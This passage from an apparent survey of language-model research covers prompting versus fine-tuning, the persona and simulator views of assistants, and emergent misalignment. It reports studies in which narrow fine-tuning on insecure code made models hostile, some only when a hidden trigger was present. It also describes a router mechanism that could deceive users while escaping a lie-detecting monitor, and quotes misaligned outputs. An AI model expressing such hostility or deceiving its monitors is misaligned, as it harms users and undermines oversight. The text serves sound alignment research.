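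Confavreux and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning as learning algorithms. They gave both the same number pairs in the same order and tested each on all 10,000 possible pairs. Llama 3 8B learned at a similar speed and reached similar accuracy either way, but the fine-tuned model was more confident and less biased toward the "which number is larger?" rule.

Fine-tuning and learning from the prompt differed more in their internal representations than in their scores. After fine-tuning, the middle layers grouped the pairs into two clusters, one for each label, much like neural collapse in ordinary classifiers. When the model learned from the prompt, its layers still distinguished individual pairs. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that losing this detail may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalize worse, but their evidence is only a correlation.

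The difference between the two algorithms isn't a fixed property of transformers. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues showed this in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, using objects with two features. Objects AX and AW had one label, BW had another, and the model had to label BX. The simplest rule uses only the first feature, so it gives BX the same label as BW. But a learner that compares whole objects would be undecided, because BX is equally similar to AX and BW.

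Small transformers trained from scratch followed the rule when the examples were in their training data, but showed no clear tendency either way when the examples were in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule from a prompt, while one with a billion parameters hardly did. Chan and colleagues also made small transformers follow the rule from a prompt by pretraining them on sequences that required it, so the way a model learns from a prompt is itself learned in pretraining.

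### Where fine-tuning wins

Models don't always generalize better from a prompt than from fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found that a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did better after plain fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms about the invented categories. Small models are generally less able to use long prompts. Even the larger model did much worse from a prompt when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words.

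Whether prompting or fine-tuning works better also depends on the number of examples. Lampinen and colleagues tested both on an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions, loosely based on taking derivatives. With only a few examples, putting them in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples to the prompt helped little, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data.

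Chlon and Huang found a similar pattern when predicting air pressure on the surface of an aircraft wing section. With 128 designs, a model trained on them did better in every run than one that read them as context. With 32, the model that read them as context did better in two of three runs. Because the two models were different, the comparison can't separate the effect of the learning method from that of the model. On two ordinary tables of data, however, TabPFN, a network that learns from the rows in its context, beat decision trees trained on the same 128 rows in every run.

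Chlon and Huang also derived a limit on how much fine-tuning can gain. They measure the value of data by how many bits it saves when predicting new outcomes. For either method, the average saving is

$$\text{saving} = \text{information kept} + \text{prior correction} - \text{decoding loss}.$$

The first term is what the model's memory retains about the new outcome. The second is the value of correcting the model's general expectations, and the third is what it loses by using its memory imperfectly. A transformer that has the entire dataset in its context has discarded none of it. Fine-tuning on the same data can't add information, so it can outperform prompting only by using that information better, and its advantage can't exceed the prompt's decoding loss. For GPT-2, an old and weak model, fine-tuning revealed a decoding loss of at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The limit doesn't apply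 when the data doesn't fit in the context window, which is often why people fine-tune.

### How fine-tuning affects learning from prompts

Developers often fine-tune a model on a task and then also supply examples in the prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can damage the model's ability to use those examples. They tested four open models on translation, and some of them also on writing database queries and interpreting commands. After ordinary fine-tuning for translation, the models did worse than the base models when the prompt contained an example very similar to the new input.

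Including examples in the fine-tuning prompts didn't necessarily fix this. Random examples were seldom useful, so training on them led the models to make even less use of similar examples later. When the examples were always similar to the input, the models learned the task less well and became somewhat more likely to copy an answer from the prompt. Mixing random and similar examples preserved both the models' ability to do the task and their ability to use similar examples. Average accuracy can hide these differences, so Malu and colleagues recommend testing with examples that range from unrelated to nearly identical to the input.

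Fine-tuning can also create an ability to learn from prompts. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) pretrained a two-layer transformer on artificial encyclopedia-style entries, each about one of 256 subjects. Every subject had eight kinds of attribute. The model learned the facts but failed on prompts of the form "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where it had to infer that the relevant attribute was the country. No training text had listed the same attribute for several subjects.

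Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on such lists for half of the subjects, after which it could complete them for the other half too. The fine-tuning also worked when its texts had a few filler words between each subject and its attribute, although the test prompts had none. The model already had the facts about the other subjects in its weights, and fine-tuning enabled it to retrieve them when given a list of examples.

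## One model that simulates many characters

A spam filter's rule describes the filter completely, but language models learn from text that follows no single rule. Physicists and people who think the Earth is flat both wrote some of that text, and a model that predicts both groups well has to continue their texts differently.

### A mixture of writers

Let x be the text so far, y its continuation and c the character who is writing. The probability of y is then a weighted average over possible characters:

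$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c).$$

A character can be a real person, a figure in a novel or a type of writer, such as an angry customer. The first factor is the probability of a character given the text so far, and the second is the probability that that character would continue with y. Xie and colleagues use the same formula to explain in-context learning, with tasks in place of characters.

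A prompt is evidence about who is writing. Suppose doctors answer a certain medical question correctly 95% of the time and other people 30% of the time. If the bare question leaves a 20% chance that a doctor will reply, the probability of a correct answer is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.30, or 43%. If the prompt looks like a page from a medical journal and raises the chance of a doctor to 90%, that probability rises to about 89%, even though the model has the same medical knowledge in both cases.

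One can write almost any distribution as a mixture, so the formula alone is not evidence about what happens inside a network. *R²A* (2026) uses a version of the formula to describe the behaviour of post-trained models, without assuming that they have separate modules for choosing a character and playing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks keep track of who is writing.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) ran a simple experiment with an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes, without naming the author. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 of these articles.

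The articles the network generated contradicted one another, so the network as a whole had no consistent beliefs. But 31% of the articles were consistent with an A-type author throughout and 33% with a B-type author, close to each type's one-third share of the training data. A linear classifier could also identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

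This may be the highest accuracy any method could reach. If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, an O-type author has a 1 in 16 chance of taking all five propositions from the same set, in which case the article so far looks just like an A-type or B-type author's. The best possible accuracy would then be 47/48, or 97.9%.

Andreas could also choose which type of author the network simulated. When the network started from the average internal state for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

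Andreas also describes an experiment on real text. Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the ratings. A single neuron predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review's score was high or low, and forcing it to an extreme value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Andreas concludes that in a model trained on people who disagree, beliefs belong only to the individual writers it represents in a given context, so it is a mistake to ask what the model itself believes.

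Base models can reproduce this variety well. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) gave models the start of a real conversation and had them write the human's next message. They compared the results with real messages using MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95–0.97 on Reddit threads and on two collections of chatbot conversations. Instruction-tuned versions of these models, prompted to continue as the user, scored substantially lower.

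In one example, a travel-planning task gave the user a private list of preferences, and the assistant opened by asking how the user was. The human and the base model, each playing the user, replied that they were fine. The instruction-tuned model also replied that it was good, but immediately added a request for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across model families, tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for humans.

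### Simulators and role play

Janus's essay "Simulators", also from 2022, distinguishes a model from the characters in its text. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that move according to those laws.

Janus claimed that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any aims, and with any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis, an older idea in AI safety that almost any aim can go with almost any level of intelligence, with the premise that agents are predictable, at least in principle. If both are true, getting better at prediction doesn't push a model towards any particular aim. It also doesn't push the characters it simulates towards competence, because a strong model should also be good at predicting a weak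 chess player.

Janus thought pretraining gives no reason to expect a predictor to steer conversations towards dull subjects to make the text easier to predict. The model predicts text that already exists, and nobody scores the consequences of anything it generates, so training doesn't reward it for influencing what comes next. This argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its own outputs.

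Accurate prediction also differs from truthfulness, because log loss only rewards fit to the text. If 70% of the people who answer a question on a forum get it wrong, the prediction with the lowest loss gives wrong answers a total probability of 70%. A better model may therefore reproduce a common mistake more faithfully than a worse one. To get correct answers from a base model, a user has to write a prompt that a correct answer would plausibly follow.

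Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, applied these ideas to chatbots. They proposed describing a chatbot's behavior as role play, so that people could use words such as "believes" and "wants" without implying that the software has a human mind. They thought a language model was closer to an improviser with many possible parts still open than to a human actor, who usually knows the part in advance.

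Shanahan and colleagues illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and answers questions about it, but a chatbot need not settle on an object, because it can give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, the chatbot names an object. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the answers. Each answer narrows the set of possible objects, and the final reply is a sample from those that remain. They noted that a chatbot could keep to one object by recording it in a hidden monologue.

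Kang and colleagues point out that a short list of traits fits a huge number of people, so two runs from the same description can produce characters with incompatible histories. Each run has sampled a different person, so they don't count this as an error. Someone who wants a consistent character has to keep the details the model generates in the prompt.

Shanahan and colleagues also used role play to distinguish three kinds of falsehood:

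- **Making things up.** The model has no settled answer, so regenerating the reply gives many different ones.
- **An honest mistake by the character.** A model whose training data ends before the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions. It gives the same answer each time, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have said so.
- **A lie by the character.** A model playing a dishonest car dealer also gives stable answers, but they change with what the buyer knows. It might lie about a car's age to someone who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to someone who knows only the age.

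A classifier's error rate would count all three as errors. We can tell them apart, at least in clear cases, by resampling the answer and changing the listener.

Shanahan and colleagues argued that the base model has no true voice and is "role-play all the way down," so a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's restrictions, doesn't reveal what the model is really like. They didn't find this very reassuring, because if a system can send email or use a bank account, a character that merely plays at self-preservation can do as much harm as one that really wants to survive.

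### Objections to the word "simulator"

Some critics accept most of this account but think "simulator" is the wrong word. A simulation suggests one definite world, whereas ryan_greenblatt argued in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* (2023) that a language model's prediction averages over every process that could have produced the text. For example, given a news story that opens with John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub, an OpenAI model seemed to assign about 90% probability to its being from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. But its prediction presumably still averaged over which of the paper's writers wrote the story and when it appeared. Janus's essay had made a similar point, so the complaint is mainly that the word misleads people.

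The other objection, which is more technical, is that a model can predict very well and still be a terrible simulator. Suppose we modify a good model so that it always gives 1% probability to a special token that never occurs in real text, and behaves completely differently once that token has appeared. On real text, the change raises the loss by only −log 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. (The post mistakenly gives 0.101.) But if the model generates 1,000 tokens, the special token has a 99.996% chance of appearing at least once.

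The effect on test loss can be even smaller. Suppose the first 30 tokens of each document are a cryptographic hash of the next 30. Such a hash is easy to check but very hard to produce before the text it depends on. The two halves always match in real documents but almost never in documents the model generates, so a model that checks for a match could do anything after a mismatch without raising its test loss. These are constructed examples, like Reizinger and colleagues' theorem about in-context learning, and they don't show that training produces such models.

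ryan_greenblatt prefers the word "predictor", but a commenter, LawrenceC, replied that it blurs the difference between the model and its characters and leads people to ask whether GPT is an agent that just wants to minimize its loss.

### From many characters to one Assistant

Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models and were unsure whether their account would still hold after fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that it mostly does. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including Andreas, Janus and Shanahan.

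On one account, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many personas, or characters with traits and aims. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which becomes the default in conversations with users. The Assistant is a character in text that the network generates, so one can sensibly discuss its preferences without attributing any to the network.

In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayes' rule. Each training example has a prompt xᵢ and a desired reply yᵢ, and it counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like:

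$$p(c \mid \text{training}) \propto p(c)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, c).$$

One therefore predicts the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on flawed examples makes a model broadly harmful. They think the strict version of this view is probably somewhat too strong.

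If the Assistant is a character, a network should also be able to learn about it from a description, whereas a spam filter can't be retrained by an email that describes its behavior. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, even though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

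Assistants also show traces of the characters in their training text. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors", as if it were human. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with a half-finished thought about hiding a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. That goal is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and it is hard to see how post-training would have rewarded the answer.

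The persona selection model explains these cases well, but the explanations came after the results were known. Measurements of what happens inside the networks test the model better.

### Persona vectors

When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues looked for directions in these activations that correspond to character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. An automatic procedure starts from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and collects activations from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

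$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$

Adding a multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait in the model's replies, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far the model's activations extend along v.

Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Marks and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning both shifted the model along these vectors. This is expected if a prompt and a training set both act as evidence about a character. The vectors also seemed to consist of concepts from pretraining. For instance, the "evil" vector broke down into components for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories.

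*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives more direct evidence of when the vectors form. The researchers extracted vectors from a base model's pretraining checkpoints and used them to steer the finished, post-trained model. Even vectors from early in pretraining worked. The paper concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only "tunes its volume". The evidence doesn't show that pretraining sets the persona, since a network could have a direction for sycophancy long before anything determines how sycophantic its Assistant will be.

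### The Assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five instructions for a role, which gave 1,200 responses per role. After discarding responses that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most.

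The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' ordinary Assistant behaviour was close to the evaluators' end, 3% of the way in from the edge. On the other main directions, it was well away from both extremes.

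Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the average activations for the Assistant and those for the other roles. They also looked for signs of it in base models. When the base version of Gemma read the post-trained version's responses, its activations had nearly the same main directions as the post-trained version's. This shows that the base model distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not that it would write them the same way.

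Lu and colleagues also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along the axis and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions describing therapists and consultants, and fewer describing people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

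Post-training holds the model only loosely in this position. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Kang and colleagues describe a post-trained model's personality as largely independent of context, but the drift suggests that this is true only for ordinary requests.

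Position on the axis also affects behaviour. The models gave harmful replies 65–89% of the time when prompted to adopt a harmful persona, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Lu and colleagues set a minimum value along the axis and raised any activations that fell below it. In Qwen and Llama, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

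"Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the demon gave more harmful replies, so the axis does not measure goodness. The directions that separate characters accounted for only 19–34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the replies.

### Features before and after post-training

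A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its post-trained version. Some features were active when people in the pretraining text were sycophantic or secretive, and injecting them made the Assistant behave the same way. In one comparison, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, including some related to refusing requests or to questions about the model's emotions.

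*Whether, Not Which* (2026) found something similar for emotion. Simple classifiers could detect emotional content from the activations of base models as well as from those of instruction-tuned ones. Post-training rearranged how the networks represented emotion but didn't create the representation.

Marks and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence may be biased. If features inherited from pretraining are easier to interpret than features added in post-training, researchers will find mostly inherited ones even if post-training has added many.

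Shared representations also don't mean that a base model already behaves like the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with a version that included texts about a desired persona from the first token. At the end of pretraining, the two models scored 49.3% and 52.1% on ConstitutionEval, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap between them appeared only after post-training, so testing the base models alone would have missed most of the added texts' effect.

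### Behaviour that no character explains

Assistants sometimes make mistakes that people rarely make. Assistants that are good at advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, replied that the equation was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was true.

Marks and colleagues compare a model's odd mistakes to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the real boiling point, but is trying to portray a character either way. Only some other purpose, such as hiding a coded message in the numbers, would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues think most odd mistakes come from a network that is simulating the Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well.

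Poor simulation is a reasonable explanation for mistakes in counting letters, since the network reads tokens rather than individual letters. But it is a weak general defence of the theory, because one could attribute almost any non-human behaviour to it. The theory would be stronger if it predicted which mistakes a network will make.

The coin-flip test is harder to explain away. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant solving a dice probability problem, one of the tasks the model most prefers, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

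A pure predictor should have given the two results nearly equal probability, since the user was flipping the coin and the Assistant couldn't control it. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each result about 50%. Across 50 combinations of five liked tasks, five disliked tasks and both assignments of heads and tails, the post-trained model consistently gave a higher probability to the result it preferred. Post-training had changed how the network predicts events outside the Assistant's own replies.

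Outside conversations, however, post-trained models usually still behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it treated them as part of a programming notebook and continued with notebook metadata. A network with strong aims of its own would presumably show them more often outside conversations.

### Does anything besides the persona have aims?

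Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether all of an AI system's aims belong to its persona. At one extreme, the network is a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, that wears the Assistant as a mask. The RLHF Book traces this image to a meme. In a February 2023 version, the monster represents pretraining and a smiley face on a stick represents reinforcement learning from human feedback. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own.

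In the router view, which is in between, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play, and the choice can serve an aim that none of the characters has. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system misleads the user although no character is lying, and a monitor that looks for signs of a character lying would probably miss the deception.

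| View | What has aims | What more reinforcement learning would do |
|---|---|---|
| **Operating system** | Only the characters | Change the Assistant's traits and skills, so that understanding the Assistant would still be enough to predict the system |
| **Router** | The characters and, in a limited way, the mechanism that chooses between them | Strengthen aims that are easy to guess from the reward, such as keeping users engaged, while each reply still sounds like some character |
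| **Shoggoth** | The network itself | Build up aims that resemble no character's and could override the Assistant in unfamiliar situations |

Both the shoggoth view and the operating-system view can explain the coin-flip result. On the shoggoth view, the network has taken on preferences that mirror the Assistant's. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues also suggest that the network may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

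Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without simulated characters. For example, networks trained from random weights, without human games, have reached superhuman play at chess and Go. Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models probably pursue goals by simulating characters instead. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. Second, simulated characters are a ready-made way to pursue goals, so training is likely to reuse them.

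They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, and the evidence for that reason is already mixed. In one study they cite, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in pretraining data. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The strength of the second reason depends on the task. A human-like character is a good starting point for conversation and coding, but a less suitable one for reading industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once.

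Post-training expanded substantially in 2025, but Marks and colleagues did not get the impression that the persona selection model became a worse guide that year, though they did not measure this. Anthropic says it is confident that the persona selection model is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is complete or will stay accurate.

Even if all the aims belong to the Assistant, that character may not stay familiar. Marks and colleagues compare post-training to evolution, which turned the same forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. By this analogy, heavy reinforcement learning could turn a human-like character into one whose origins are recognizable but whose aims no human writer ever had. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* similarly argues that a persona that resembles a good person today would not develop into a superintelligence the way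 a human would, so its values could end up quite different.

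## Why narrow fine-tuning changes unrelated behaviour

Experience with classifiers suggests that further training on one task will change how a model does that task and, at worst, erode its other abilities (catastrophic forgetting). A spam filter retrained on fake invoices may get worse at spotting lottery scams, but it will still only sort email.

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues discovered by accident that training a language model to write insecure code also made it hostile to humans in conversations unrelated to code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, contradicts the expectation that narrow fine-tuning changes only the trained behaviour. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

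### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for simple Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that it didn't mention. They then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects. Its answer to a request for three philosophical thoughts included "Humans should be enslaved by AI", according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). Other answers expressed admiration for the Nazis or gave dangerous advice without a warning.

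Most answers were still normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions the researchers selected and 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

Evans (2025) described three controls in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the work. Training on secure code caused no misalignment. Training on insecure code that the user had requested for a reason such as teaching a security class caused almost none. The third was a jailbroken model, which the team had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. It behaved very differently from the insecure-code model, which still refused most such requests.

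The requested-code control is the most informative because the assistant's code was nearly identical to the code in the main experiment. Only the user's request had changed, so the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment.

Another possible explanation is that the new training may have worn away some of OpenAI's training of GPT-4o to behave well, exposing something closer to the base model. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for a similar explanation. It describes a test in which an unmodified GPT-4o judged whether answers came from a human or a language model, and rated the insecure-code model's answers as far more likely to be human.

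But the loss of safety training can't explain misalignment in models that never had it. Evans reported that base models also became misaligned after training on insecure code, and more so than instruction-tuned models when both were tested in the same way. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

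Training on insecure code misaligned the stronger of two models more. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had a judge model score answers for alignment from 0 to 100. After this training, GPT-4o's score fell from 93 to 68, and the score of the newer, stronger GPT-4.1 fell from 93 to 42. Both models' scores stayed above 93 after training on secure code.

The training data doesn't need to contain code or even sentences. Evans described a dataset of number sequences that a model wrote when instructed to be evil. The sequences included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Models fine-tuned on these sequences, without the instructions, also gave misaligned answers, at least when the test questions had a similar format to the training prompts.

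The effect can also depend on a trigger, so a developer who tests the model without it can miss the misalignment. When the training data contained insecure code only after a particular trigger, the model was misaligned only when that trigger was present.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers to check whether experts would have expected the result. According to the team's description, reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), respondents rated how surprising each result on a long list of possible experimental results would be. The list mixed the real findings with plausible alternatives, which reduced the influence of hindsight. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) say that experts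 failed to predict the result and conclude that the field understands inductive biases poorly.

### Training data as evidence about a character

One explanation is the persona selection model, which treats the Assistant as a character that the network simulates. Someone who secretly puts security holes in a beginner's code is unlikely to be a kind and competent helper. Training on examples of such code should therefore make the network more likely to portray the Assistant as malicious, and a malicious character will also behave badly on unrelated subjects such as history or money.

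Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious author is four times as likely as a well-meaning one to write each insecure sample. After n samples, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds} = \frac{1}{999} \times 4^{\,n}.$$

After three samples, the odds that the author is malicious are 64 to 999, a probability of about 6%. After five they are 1,024 to 999, or about even, and after ten they are more than 1,000 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, a well-meaning author is just as likely as a malicious one to provide it, so the odds stay at 1 to 999 however many samples there are.

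The same reasoning applies to cases without malice. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states. The bird names were evidence that the writer lived in the nineteenth century.

However, a character who sabotages code but is otherwise decent fits the insecure-code data equally well. Every training example is about code, so the examples can't distinguish this character from a generally malicious one. Which one the model learns depends on which was more plausible before fine-tuning. Evans points out that nothing in the data pushes the model to stay well behaved outside coding. The models were more misaligned on unrelated questions phrased like coding prompts, which suggests that they had also learned some of the narrower pattern.

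A strict Bayesian reading doesn't easily explain the size of the effect. If ten samples are enough for near certainty that the character is malicious, 6,000 should leave no doubt, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 20% of the time on the selected questions. The Bayesian reading could still be right, because a malicious character might hide its malice most of the time.

Marks and colleagues consider pure conditioning somewhat too strong an account for a different reason. If fine-tuning only supplied evidence about the Assistant, it should not change the network's predictions about anything else. But in the coin-flip test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences also affected its predictions of the user's text. The model also always changed the subject when the researchers gave it the opening of a document on making anthrax, with no chat formatting and no Assistant.

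Nadaf looked for the effect of intent at the start of fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open 14-billion-parameter model. Each test question had one misaligned answer and one aligned answer of similar length. Nadaf measured the margin between their log-probabilities, which rises when the misaligned answer becomes relatively more likely. The first training step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code with an educational request. The difference was in this direction for 69% of 75 groups of questions, but it was only about 7% as large as the effect that the two datasets shared.

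The difference did not appear in what the models wrote. After 375 steps, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5–8.0%, the reverse of the original order. The best evidence that the user's request matters is therefore still the GPT-4o experiment, and the claim is less certain for small open models.

Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers can also cause some misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, as expected if bad answers are evidence of a bad author. But the upvoted answers, which are hard to see as evidence of malice, also caused some.

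### Amplifying features that already exist

The character account describes what a network seems to infer. Other researchers look for the mechanisms inside the network that would make such an inference affect unrelated behaviour.

Wang and colleagues first showed that many kinds of data produce the effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model's advice to a user who needed money quickly was to rob a bank.

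Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment when Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

They then searched GPT-4o for that representation:

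1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each of these to the original model's activations and identified ten that produced the most misalignment while the answers stayed coherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models' activations reduced misalignment.
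4. They looked at which texts activated the ten features.

The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues called the toxic persona feature, was active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask a model to adopt a persona. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. The change in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the team's comparison of fine-tuning datasets.

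This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens a villain feature the network already learned during pretraining. Strengthening this feature makes bad medical advice more probable, which lowers the training loss on a dataset of bad medical advice. But the feature also affects text about many other subjects, so the model's behaviour changes there too.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. When they added one feature to an ordinary version of Gemma 3 27B, the model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time. Fine-tuning had produced at most 35% in any of the four models. Features chosen at random from those that had shifted most almost never had an effect, so the result doesn't come merely from disturbing the network.

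Vetter and colleagues also looked for the source of these features. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they searched a million web documents from an open collection for text that activated the features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model derived from them did.

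The character account could explain the difference, since a reply in the Assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a story about a villain. But the pairs also differed from the stories in format and phrasing, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

### Removing the persona subspace

Wang and colleagues found their features by comparing models before and after fine-tuning. Nadaf instead identified a set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training.

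Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space that best captured this difference. The four sets of directions overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

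Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model at a high enough strength made 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are strong evidence that directions present before the fine-tuning can cause the misalignment.

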